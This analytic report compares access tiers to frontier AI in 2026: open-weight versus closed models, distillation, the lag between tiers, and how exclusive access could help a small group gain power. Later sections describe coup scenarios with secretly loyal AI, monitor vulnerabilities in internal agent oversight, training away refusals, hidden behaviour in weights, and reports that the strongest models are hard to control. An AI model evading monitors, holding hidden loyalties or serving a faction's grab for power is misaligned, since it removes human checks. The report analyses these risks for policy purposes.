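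### What it does not add

Users of open-weight models have more control over their models than any other users outside the developer, but they usually get them last. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and had published the weights by November 5, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Mistral previewed Large 4 on October 6 and planned to test it with developers, security specialists and governments for about three weeks before publishing the weights, according to Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026).

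People who waited for the weights got a better model, because Mistral kept training it in the meantime and raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28% to 41%. Amazon's Ergo is an exception to the usual order, because Amazon published the weights on December 1, the same day it announced the model, although it had already tested Ergo on work from its own businesses.

Nor does a download include the hardware. The table lists four leading open-weight models and the smallest set-up that would run each one.

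| Model | Developer | Weights published in 2026 | Parameters | Minimum hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | July 27 | 2.8 trillion | 8 Nvidia B300 chips or 16 B200s |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | Early November | About the same | Probably the same, since it is K3 with more training |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | Late October | 1 trillion | Probably similar to Ergo |
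| Ergo | Amazon, United States | December 1 | 1.1 trillion | 8 Nvidia B200 or H200 chips |

The figures for K3 come from *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide by vLLM, a project that makes software for running models. Gupta gives a price of $400,000 to $500,000 for an eight-chip server for Ergo in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*. Two such servers, enough for K3, would cost up to $1 million.

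Running K3 at full strength for many users takes more than eight B300s, which barely hold the model and leave little memory for long conversations. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips. 快刀青衣 estimates that this hardware costs more than 17 million yuan (about $2.4 million), while ifeng puts the chips alone at 25.6 million yuan (about $3.6 million). At full load, 64 top-end chips draw nearly 45 kilowatts, far more than a home's electrical connection can supply.

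Renting chips makes the cost manageable for a small company or a well-funded laboratory. Hyperstack, a cloud provider, ran K3 on 32 older chips that together cost $64 an hour, or about $46,000 for a month of continuous use. Hyperstack also needed people who could get the model working on chips that the official guide did not list.

Paying by the token is cheapest for most users. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and Amazon charges $1 and $3 for Ergo. If all three models used the same number of tokens, the bug-fixing task that costs $4 on Fable 5.2 would cost $1 on Kimi and $0.40 on Ergo. Gupta cites a test in which running Ergo privately cost about twice as much as renting it by the token, so a company that wants to keep its data in house has to pay more.

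### How close the best open models are

In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on an index of general ability compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53. Willison notes that no open model had ever performed so well against frontier models.

Amazon (2026) published a broader comparison when it launched Ergo. It shows that the gap depends heavily on the kind of work.

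| Test (score out of 100) | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mistral Large 4 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, a public coding test | 74.2 | 77.9 | 59.1 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| Amazon's private coding tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 39.4 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3 | 35.7 | 3.1 | 61.2 | 70.2 |
| Amazon's private very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 7.5 | 60.1 | 72.6 |

Kimi beats both Claude models on DeepSWE, but on very long tasks Fable 5.2 scores more than three times as high as any open model. Amazon ran most of these tests and wanted Ergo to look good, but that gives it no obvious reason to exaggerate the lead of closed models. Agents can replace the most human work on long tasks, so a company that picks a model by its score on a short coding test may be disappointed.

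The safeguards on closed models can narrow the gap. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that K3 scored 42 on a test of long coding jobs and Fable 5 scored 35. Fable had fallen back to a weaker model on 35% of the tasks, which Moonshot says may have lowered its score. A user whose work often sets off Anthropic's classifiers might therefore do better with an open model, even one that is weaker overall.

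### Distillation

A developer can distil a closed model by sending it many tasks, collecting its answers and training another model to produce similar ones. Learning from worked solutions usually takes much less computing power than finding them by trial and error. If the developer then publishes the new model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can use some of the closed model's ability.

Distillation can pass on only what the original model's answers reveal. It could have helped Moonshot catch up with Fable, which is sold to the public, but not with an unreleased model such as Anthropic's Model 2.

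In July 2026, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said his agency saw Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual property theft, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

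Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. It is a standard technique, but that doesn't address the complaint that Chinese companies broke the terms of use for American models.

It is harder to say how much distillation has contributed. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, which seems more likely. K3 uses new methods for handling long texts, and vLLM had to redesign part of its software to support them. Moonshot could not have copied that kind of engineering from a chatbot's answers. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* credits the newer model's gains to much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, though Moonshot would be unlikely to acknowledge any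 distillation from Claude. Computing power is also in dispute, since the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips.

### The dispute over policy

The US review framework of August 2026 appears to exempt open models. Stan reports that the White House mostly left developers of open models out when it previewed the text, so most of them have not read it.

The exemption is odd on safety grounds, because a check before release is more valuable for open models. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model after launch can add a filter or suspend the model, as Anthropic did in June, but the publisher of an open model can do neither. However, an American review would not bind Moonshot or Zhipu, and if it delayed only American open models, more companies would probably use Chinese ones.

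In July OpenAI and Anthropic warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. According to Axios, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers cannot revoke access to published weights, update their safeguards or prevent misuse. OpenAI, which has released an open model, said it supported openness within a national framework but did not explain how that would work. Its spokesperson said Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness".

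Critics, including David Sacks, replied that rules on open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which large companies use regulation to keep out competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic do stand to gain from such rules, because open models compete with the products they sell. Amodei's description of the problem is still accurate, and the disagreement is about whether the benefits of open models are worth the loss of control.

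Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Scientists can modify an open model, study its internals, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same weights. Supporters of open models also fear that a crackdown on distillation would affect models whose developers never distilled anything. That fear is reasonable, because it is hard to tell from a model's weights where it learned a skill.

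In a November report, the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users of Chinese open models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs warned that American companies would need years to remove the models. They recommended keeping such models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives.

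Running a Chinese model on an American company's own servers does not in itself send data to China, so the risk is smaller than with a Chinese app. A developer could still train hidden behaviour into the weights, and buyers have no reliable way to rule that out. The chairs' restriction is a sensible precaution for a power grid, but it would be hard to justify for a university laboratory.

Ergo gives American companies an alternative, but Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on eight of the nine public tests in Amazon's comparison. Ergo won all three of Amazon's private tests.

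### Do open models limit exclusive advantage?

If anyone can download a model nearly as good as the best one, a company or government with exclusive access to the best one gains only the difference between them. Kimi K3 appeared in July, weeks after the US government had kept the best American models from most of the world. It ranked fourth worldwide on Artificial Analysis's index, slightly behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. A European company that had lost access to Fable in June could have switched to K3 for much of its work without asking any government.

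But K3 would have served a security agency that had lost Mythos 5 less well, since it solved only a third of the tasks on Moonshot's exploit test. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been a much better substitute by November, though Moonshot says it is still behind the best closed models. How much open-weight models limit the advantage of exclusive access therefore depends on the capability. In late 2026, they limited it tightly for short coding tasks but only loosely for very long ones.

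The limit also works only for people who can run or rent the model, and only while developers keep publishing weights. Moonshot, Mistral and Amazon do so for their own commercial reasons and could stop. Old copies would remain, but closed models would increasingly outperform them. An open model that arrives months later also does not help if the first holder has already used its lead to gain something lasting, such as a stolen secret or a much better successor model.

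Opponents argue that open models mostly help people who should not have them. An attacker who downloads the weights needs no approval, and the developer cannot monitor what they do. This is a serious danger when the model can find flaws that defenders have not yet repaired, and Project Glasswing left many of those waiting for repair. The danger is smaller where defenders can make repairs quickly, since they can use the same weights. Mistral has worked with security vendors to test Large 4 at reproducing and patching flaws, and a defender whom Anthropic has turned down can use it immediately. The balance is worse for defenders in biology, because protecting people against a new pathogen takes much longer than patching software.

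Critics also argue that owners of large data centres benefit most from free weights. 快刀青衣 expects cloud providers and large companies with private data to be the main beneficiaries of K3, and notes that Nvidia, which sells the chips, signed an open letter defending open models. Amazon gives Ergo away and also charges people to run it. Someone with 10,000 chips can run thousands of copies of a model on one problem, which helps most when repeated attempts make success more likely.

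Competition among cloud providers lets more people benefit. At Amazon's price, $20 pays for 50 of the tasks described earlier, ten times as many as on Fable. Competition also helps when the developer is short of computing capacity. Huxiu's *KIMI之殇* (2026) reports that after Kimi K3.1 Pro launched, some Moonshot subscribers nearly reached their limits after a few complex tasks. Once the weights were released, other companies with spare chips could offer the model too.

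Open weights thus move power from the companies that control models to the companies and governments that control chips. The Pentagon spent most of 2026 fighting Anthropic over two prohibited uses of Claude. An army with its own data centre could instead download Kimi K3.1 Pro, try to train away its refusals and use it without negotiating with anyone, though it would have to accept a model that is much weaker on long tasks.

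## How far each tier is behind the one above it

The gap between two access tiers can be weeks by one measure and many months by another. Much of the confusion about who is ahead comes from mixing up three measures.

The release delay is the number of days between two tiers' first uses of the same model, which anyone can count once the developer discloses both dates. The score gap is the difference, in points on the same test, between the best models that two tiers can use on a given date. The access lag is the time until the lower tier has an equal capability from any source.

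If a developer eventually gives everyone the full model, the access lag can't be longer than the release delay, because the release ends the lag. The lag can be much shorter if a competitor releases an equally capable model first. But if the developer releases a version with some abilities blocked, the access lag for those abilities continues after the release.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines an open-weight model's lag as the time between its release and the earliest date on which any closed model had at least the same score. By this method, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because it matched GPT-5.4 on Artificial Analysis's index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, nine points below Fable 5's score of 60.

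### Turning points into months

A simple formula converts a score gap into time:

lag in months ≈ score difference ÷ points of progress per month

Measuring the rate of progress requires a test that covers many models over several years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index of general capability. The best score on this index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or nearly 1.2 points a month. The table applies the formula to two Chinese open-weight models and compares the results with the lags counted from actual release dates.

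| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release in 2026 | June 16 | July 16 |
| Score | 152.0 | 157.3 |
| Points behind Fable 5 (162.5) | 10.5 | 5.2 |
| Lag by the formula | 9.0 months | 4.4 months |
| First closed model to score as high | Gemini 3 Pro, November 18, 2025 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 5, 2026 |
| Lag counted from release dates | 6.9 months | 4.4 months |

The two methods agree for Kimi K3 but differ by two months for GLM-5.2. The formula assumes smooth progress, and Epoch AI's trend line reached 152 points in late September 2025. But scores jump when new models are released, and no closed model reached 152 until Gemini 3 Pro came out in November.

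The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range is 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5 and 154.7 to 159.7 for Kimi K3. At the extremes, Kimi K3 could be level with Fable 5 or more than nine months behind it. Those extremes are unlikely, but the 4.4-month gap is only a rough estimate.

A larger problem is choosing the rate of progress used to convert a score gap into months. Before models began to write out their reasoning, the best score rose by only six points a year, and at that rate Kimi K3's gap would equal ten months. *Section 2*, hugobowne's summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that progress on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on when the acceleration is assumed to have started.

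The formula also only estimates how long ago the leaders were at the followers' current level. How long the followers will take to catch up depends on their own rate of progress.

### Mythos from staff to the public

Anthropic has disclosed enough dates to follow one family of models through several tiers.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first staff use |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Staff get an early version of Mythos Preview | 0 |
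| April 7 | Anthropic announces partner access through Project Glasswing | 42 |
| June 9 | Fable 5 goes on general sale | 105 |
| June 12 | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 108 |
| June 26 | The government lets approved US organisations have Mythos 5 back | 122 |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns to general sale | 127 |
| October 6 | Individual security researchers can apply for a Mythos model | 224 |

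Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the company was worried enough about the model to hold a 24-hour alignment review before widespread staff use. It had never held such a review before.

The staff's lead over the partners was probably shorter than 42 days, because many partners had already been using the model for several weeks by April 7. Staff also started with an early version, and Epoch AI later found that an early version was much weaker at cyberattacks than the one partners received. If staff had a similar version in February, they had the full capability for even less time before partners did.

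The 63 days between April 7 and June 9 are better understood as a lag in access to most of what Mythos Preview could do, such as programming and research, than as a release delay, because Fable 5 is strictly a newer model. The actual lag may have been shorter. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on April 23, 16 days after the Glasswing announcement, and it scored less than a point below Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index. The index has no score for Mythos Preview, so it can't be used to tell whether GPT-5.5 Pro was already as capable.

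The public had Fable 5 for three days and then lost it for almost three weeks, so counting to the first day of use also understates the wait for reliable access. Someone who needed that had to wait until July 1, 85 days after the partners got access.

Subscribers still had less access to cyberattack skills than trusted partners after June 9. Anthropic gave the unblocked version, Mythos 5, only to trusted partners, while Fable 5 passed flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. On the security firm Irregular's test of complete cyberattacks, Opus 4.8 succeeded 16.6% of the time, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. The model that answered subscribers' flagged requests in June was therefore only a little more than half as successful on this test as Mythos Preview, which partners had received in April. Counting Opus 4.8's own refusals would widen the gap.

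By December 5, 242 days after the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic still did not offer the general public a Mythos model with those abilities unblocked. OpenAI's public models refused most of the same work. An anonymous user could get such abilities only from an open-weight model, and at least one was available that way by late October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. This is easier than finding and attacking an unknown flaw, because a published fix reveals where the flaw is.

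### Why Model 2's scores disagree

Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, an internal model, so its lead can't be measured by release delay. The lead has to be estimated from scores, and two of the scores in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* conflict.

On Anthropic's capability index, Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz considers about a month of progress. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, the lead would be 1.3 months, if a point is worth roughly the same on both indexes. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

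The formula can't convert this lead of 12.5 percentage points into months, because Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview but scored lower, which makes the rate of progress between them negative. At launch, Anthropic called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had ever trained, so the research test seems to measure something other than general ability, or to vary by several points for no important reason.

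The two results most likely disagree because they measure different things. An index averages many skills, and a company that wants a model for its own research has little reason to improve skills that the research doesn't require. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic left out general skills that Model 2 didn't need, and that the index therefore understates the model's lead. Old tests could also understate it, since a model can't gain many points on benchmarks where its predecessors already scored near the maximum.

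The research score is the more relevant one for Anthropic's staff, because much of their use of the model is for research. It suggests a lead of more than a month in that work, though how much more is unknown. It does not mean that Model 2 can do 62.8% of a researcher's job. Even in its later system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic put Fable 5.1 well below its human researchers and engineers.

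The public may have caught up quickly on the general index. If Model 2 was about a month ahead on July 15, the date the *Risk Report* covers, a model on the usual trend would have matched it by late August. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 by September 1.

### Ahead of the trend or ahead of rivals

The best outside estimate of Mythos Preview's lead in hacking comes from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), which combined about 15 cybersecurity tests into one index. Most of the tests measure exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months.

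Seven months ahead of the trend means that a line drawn through earlier models would have reached the same level in about November, not that the nearest rival was seven months behind. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 16 days after the Glasswing announcement, was two to three months ahead of the trend. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in April was therefore probably closer to four months, though the ranges for the two models overlap.

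Some early comparisons had found almost no lead. Epoch AI attributes this to some testers using the early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others using tests on which both models scored near the maximum. Newer, harder tests showed a clear difference between the models. On one of the simulated networks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses for testing, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it.

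The lead in finding flaws is much less certain. Twenty-one large organisations reported 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. The increase may not all be due to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had also just given its partners generous credits to search for flaws. Older models might have found many of the same ones with that budget. In curl, a heavily checked program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. So a tier without Mythos Preview was perhaps months behind at attacking software but much less far behind at finding flaws.

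### The 6-to-18-month forecast

On April 7, 2026, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, predicted that other companies would release models with abilities similar to Mythos's in 6 to 18 months, or between October 2026 and October 2027. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* also reported that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model, so even six months looked slow at the time.

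OpenAI matched Mythos Preview sooner, roughly three to five months after Glasswing's announcement, depending on which model counts as equal. GPT-5.5 came close in April but was clearly weaker at developing attacks. On June 26, 80 days after the announcement, OpenAI gave selected companies GPT-5.6 Sol, which it said was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting flaws. By September 3, GPT-6 Astra had reached the level that OpenAI calls "Critical".

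It is harder to say when other companies matched Mythos Preview. In August, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) announced GLM-5.3. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In April, Axios had reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on the first attempt 83.1% of the time at what appears to be the same kind of task. Taken alone, these figures would mean Zhipu had caught up in about four months.

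But Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. On ExploitBench, a harder test of developing attacks, GLM-5.3 scored below both GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. In October Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models. Counting back from its August launch gives January or February, before Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview.

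In June 2026, Anthropic forecast that many companies would catch up in 6 to 12 months. The nearest rival caught up sooner than that. For most other companies, the forecast can't be judged yet because it runs until June 2027.

OpenAI's progress matters less to defenders than these dates suggest, because OpenAI also restricted its strongest cyber features and most attackers still lacked the capability. The defenders' head start ends when someone offers an equally capable model without effective safeguards, or when attackers steal one. Zhipu at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments, so even a developer of open-weight models may delay a wider release.

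### How far behind open-weight models are

Estimates of the open-weight lag range from about three months to ten, mostly because they measure different skills.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability since January | 4 months on average |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 only | 3.4 months |
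| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is the source of the estimate by AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute tested models on 70 short security tasks and in simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The gap had narrowed, since open models from January to September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

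The institute warns that this doesn't show how soon open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. A four-month lag can also mean a large difference in ability if the leading models have just improved sharply. The lag can therefore be consistent with CAISI's conclusion that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

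Epoch AI's figures for general ability have the same problem. Between January and May 2026, open models were on average four months, or eight points, behind closed ones. At 14 points a year, eight points would be almost seven months. Much of the difference between four months and seven probably comes from the jumps between releases, since a closed model that passes the score an open model later reaches often passes it by several points.

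The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models lag by four to six months on nine public benchmarks, but by eight to ten months on eight private ones. A developer can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, and raise its score without making it equally good at new problems. The private tests are therefore likely to be a better guide, although the two groups also cover different skills.

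That analysis dates each gap to the day an open model closes it, so a sudden catch-up can look like a long lag on that day. Kimi K2.5, for example, has one data point of ten months, although *How far behind are open models?* notes that the model itself was less than ten months behind the frontier.

The four-month estimate for general ability also predates Kimi K3.1 Pro. In October, only Opus 5.5 scored higher than Kimi on Artificial Analysis's index, so the lag on that index was at most the time since Opus 5.5's release. But Kimi's scores on Amazon's very long tasks were less than a fifth of Fable 5.2's. For late 2026, a few months is a fair estimate of the lag on short, common tasks, and six or seven months is the best available figure for cybersecurity. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for very long tasks, where the lag is probably longer.

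### What outsiders can't measure

All of these estimates are based on models that outsiders know about. Outsiders can calculate the staff's head start on Mythos Preview only because Anthropic published the date of February 24. Epoch AI's index compares open models with closed models that developers have released, so it leaves out any lead that staff have with unreleased ones. If Axios's November reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have much stronger models internally are right, open-weight users are further behind the companies' staff than any figure in the table shows.

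One exception was a pilot study of misalignment risks from February 16 to March 16, 2026, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The pilot doesn't cover what the companies have built since, but regular studies like it could show how far ahead staff are if the evaluators were free to publish scores and dates.

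Saturated tests make gaps look smaller than they are, because the formula turns a tiny difference in points into a tiny lag. Developers and evaluators can write harder tests, but this takes time, and they may never run older models on them. Index scores can also change when the publisher revises the mix of tests. Fable 5 scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's index in June, while the newer Fable 5.1 scored 53 in October, almost certainly because the index changed rather than because the newer model is worse.

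Unequal computing power can raise or lower the estimates. AISI allowed every model up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated networks. This compares the models fairly but poorly reflects what their users can afford. An attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek, though the extra attempts would help only if they didn't all get stuck at the same step.

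Developer staff can run a stronger model than customers can, and give it far more computing power than most customers could buy. Release delays and score gaps don't capture the difference in computing power, because both are zero for two people with the same model, even if one runs a thousand agents and the other runs one. Measuring this difference would require tests with the computing power each tier really has, and developers rarely disclose how much their own staff use.

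## Which tiers could give an advantage in gaining power

A head start of a few months affects who holds power only if someone can turn it into money, votes, secrets or control of an institution. Stead and Hobbs define power in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. By that definition, a company that wins customers with a better model gains a little power. The larger worry is that a small group could gain control of a government or an economy and nobody could remove them.

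The argument that exclusive access concentrates power has four premises:

1. The holder can do things with the model that rivals cannot match.
2. The holder can turn the model to personal or factional ends without being stopped.
3. The lead lasts long enough to act.
4. The gain outlasts the lead.

The argument depends on all four premises. For example, a bank may have a hacking tool that its rivals lack, but if the developer watches how the bank uses it, the bank can't do much with it beyond securing its own systems. The premises can also be partly true, so a tier can give its members a modest advantage without putting anyone in charge of a country.

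### How a small group could take over

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues in detail that AI could make it easier to seize a state illegally. Anyone attempting this has always needed many helpers, such as soldiers and officials, and any of them can refuse or reveal the plan. AI systems that did the helpers' work would remove this check. A head of government or a company's leaders could deploy systems that obey them personally instead of the law. Someone involved in building the systems could give them secret loyalties that testers fail to find. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that beats the best human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design.

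Stix and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of their company's next model. They may start with harmless tasks and gradually begin pursuing their own aims. They use the model to write persuasive material, find psychological weaknesses in people they want to influence, and plan complex schemes. Corporate abuse usually requires assistants and leaves a paper trail, but this group might avoid both. If the armed forces relied heavily on AI by then, the group could hack military systems or exploit hidden loyalties in them, and paralyse the response before opponents could organise.

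Outsiders might not notice the build-up if a company's AI improved itself mainly through better software, because the company would not need many more chips and so would not be building new data centres. The company could also gain power without planning to, if a government came to depend on its models for military operations or policy advice.

There is no public evidence that anyone has tried this. The scenario assumes AI that outperforms the best people at politically important tasks, and its most dramatic version also assumes armed forces that run largely on AI. Late-2026 models are very strong in some of the relevant skills and unproven in others.

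### Advice and persuasion

The best evidence of political skill in AI models is on persuasion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. In one, some people chatted with an AI that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition, while others watched a short video of a human advocate making the same case. The chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points and the video by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a campaign advertisement from an earlier study.

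These effects are large, but the researchers measured them right after the conversation, among people who had signed up for a survey. Voters can ignore a chatbot, and those it persuades may change their minds again before an election.

Anyone could use these models. On tuition, the most persuasive model, Claude Sonnet 4, moved opinion by 22.4 points, and the least persuasive, Grok 4, moved it by 18.8. That 3.6-point gap is about half the gap between the average chatbot and the video. A campaign therefore seems to gain more from using any good model than from getting the best one early.

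The evidence on strategic advice comes mostly from business. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared how well models and people predicted which projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. The ranking by the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual results, while human evaluators scored between 0.04 and 0.45. Unlike a Kickstarter project, however, a political opponent changes plans to defeat the person making the forecast. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also available to the public, so the study does not show that an unreleased model gives much better political advice than one already on sale.

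One objection is that gaining power takes people, money and legitimacy as well as advice. A plan for a coup, for example, is useless if no soldiers follow it. Scholars quoted in AlterNet's *Political operatives are weaponizing a new tool that could reshape elections forever* expect AI to multiply the work that campaign consultants can do, but one of them stresses that politics still needs a human touch to inspire people and build trust.

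AI can supply labour as well as advice. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. If AI could do most of that work, a leader would need to persuade far fewer people to cooperate. A leader with enough AI workers could also earn the money to pay for the rest.

Legitimacy is harder to automate, because judges, officers and voters have to accept a new ruler, or at least not resist. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading other forces to stay out of the way, but that mature democracies almost never have coups. The need for acceptance strongly limits how much AI can help someone take power for now, because people still run armies and governments. That limit would weaken if AI took over much of their work.

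### Hacking, surveillance and AI research

Exclusive access gives its clearest advantage in hacking. Mythos Preview was months ahead of earlier models at attacking software, and the public versions that followed blocked those abilities. Someone who can break into a rival's systems can read private messages, steal plans or shut down services without persuading anybody. However, the published tests measure success against software and practice networks, and an attacker seeking power would also need to know which real systems matter, avoid detection and use what they find.

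For surveillance, the model matters less than the data. An agency with phone records and camera footage can use AI to sort through more of it than its analysts could read. It probably doesn't need the newest model for much of that work, since summarising messages and matching names are fairly easy tasks. Stead and Hobbs similarly distinguish unequal access to AI from an unequal advantage from it. Their example is a government that combines AI with its existing security apparatus to repress its citizens. A citizen with the same model gains no comparable advantage. Delaying a model's release to police forces by six months would therefore do little to protect people from a force that already has the data.

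AI research differs from other uses because an advantage in it can grow. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of an average fourfold gain in staff productivity with Mythos Preview. The company's research as a whole had still not doubled in speed by the summer, probably because a researcher who writes code four times as fast still has to wait for experiments and share chips. Better research does not directly give a company political power, but it can produce the next model sooner, and that model may be better at everything else.

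### Who could stop a misuse

A model's own refusals are one obstacle to using it to gain power. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models with requests for help with gaining power or taking it from others. The models refused 3.1% of requests in which the user gained power at nobody's expense. They refused 23.6% of requests to take power from someone else, and 41.3% when the target was a whole society.

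The models refused more often when more people stood to lose, but they still helped with more than half of the attempts to take power from a society. Average refusal rates ranged from about 1% for the most compliant model to about 35% for the strictest, so a user could choose a more compliant one. Martorell and colleagues tested single messages with reasoning switched off, and the requests named no illegal methods, so a model might respond differently to an explicit plan for a coup. The researchers also found that models refused more often when the user claimed to be an AI agent, which could hinder someone trying to run a conspiracy through agents.

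Refusals do little to stop anyone who has the weights and can retrain the model. Even without retraining, changing a system's standing instructions may be enough. Stix and colleagues warn that an employee who can freely change those instructions could tell the system to always act in the employee's own interest.

Monitoring is another obstacle. OpenAI monitors all internal use of its frontier models, so an employee who asked one to blackmail a senator would risk triggering an alert. But Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks of attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring and securing its internal agents. An ordinary employee probably couldn't count on finding such a vulnerability in time, but an executive might not need one if the people who review the alerts report to that executive.

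Stix and colleagues distinguish between models open to a whole company, to chosen teams, and to only a few people, such as its leaders. Restricting a model to a small group protects it from careless staff but leaves fewer people to notice if that group misuses it. Outsiders rarely know which arrangement a company uses. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies should disclose roughly how many employees can use their internal models and how senior they are.

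However, employees do leak information. Axios's November report relied on people who described internal debates that Anthropic and OpenAI would presumably have preferred to keep private. Such leaks are one of the better reasons to doubt that a large project could stay secret. But 80,000 Hours expects AI to replace more and more employees, which would weaken this protection by leaving fewer potential whistleblowers.

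80,000 Hours suggests that people might avoid using AI to seize power for fear that a misaligned model could act against them. That fear would be reasonable in late 2026, because both companies have reportedly found their strongest models hard to control. But it would do little to stop someone reckless, and progress in making models obedient would remove it.

### How long a lead has to last

Rivals are usually only months behind, which is a serious problem for any plan that takes years, such as secretly building a military force. It matters much less for a short plan. An attacker with a working exploit can copy a political party's emails in hours, and a well-timed leak can affect an election in weeks.

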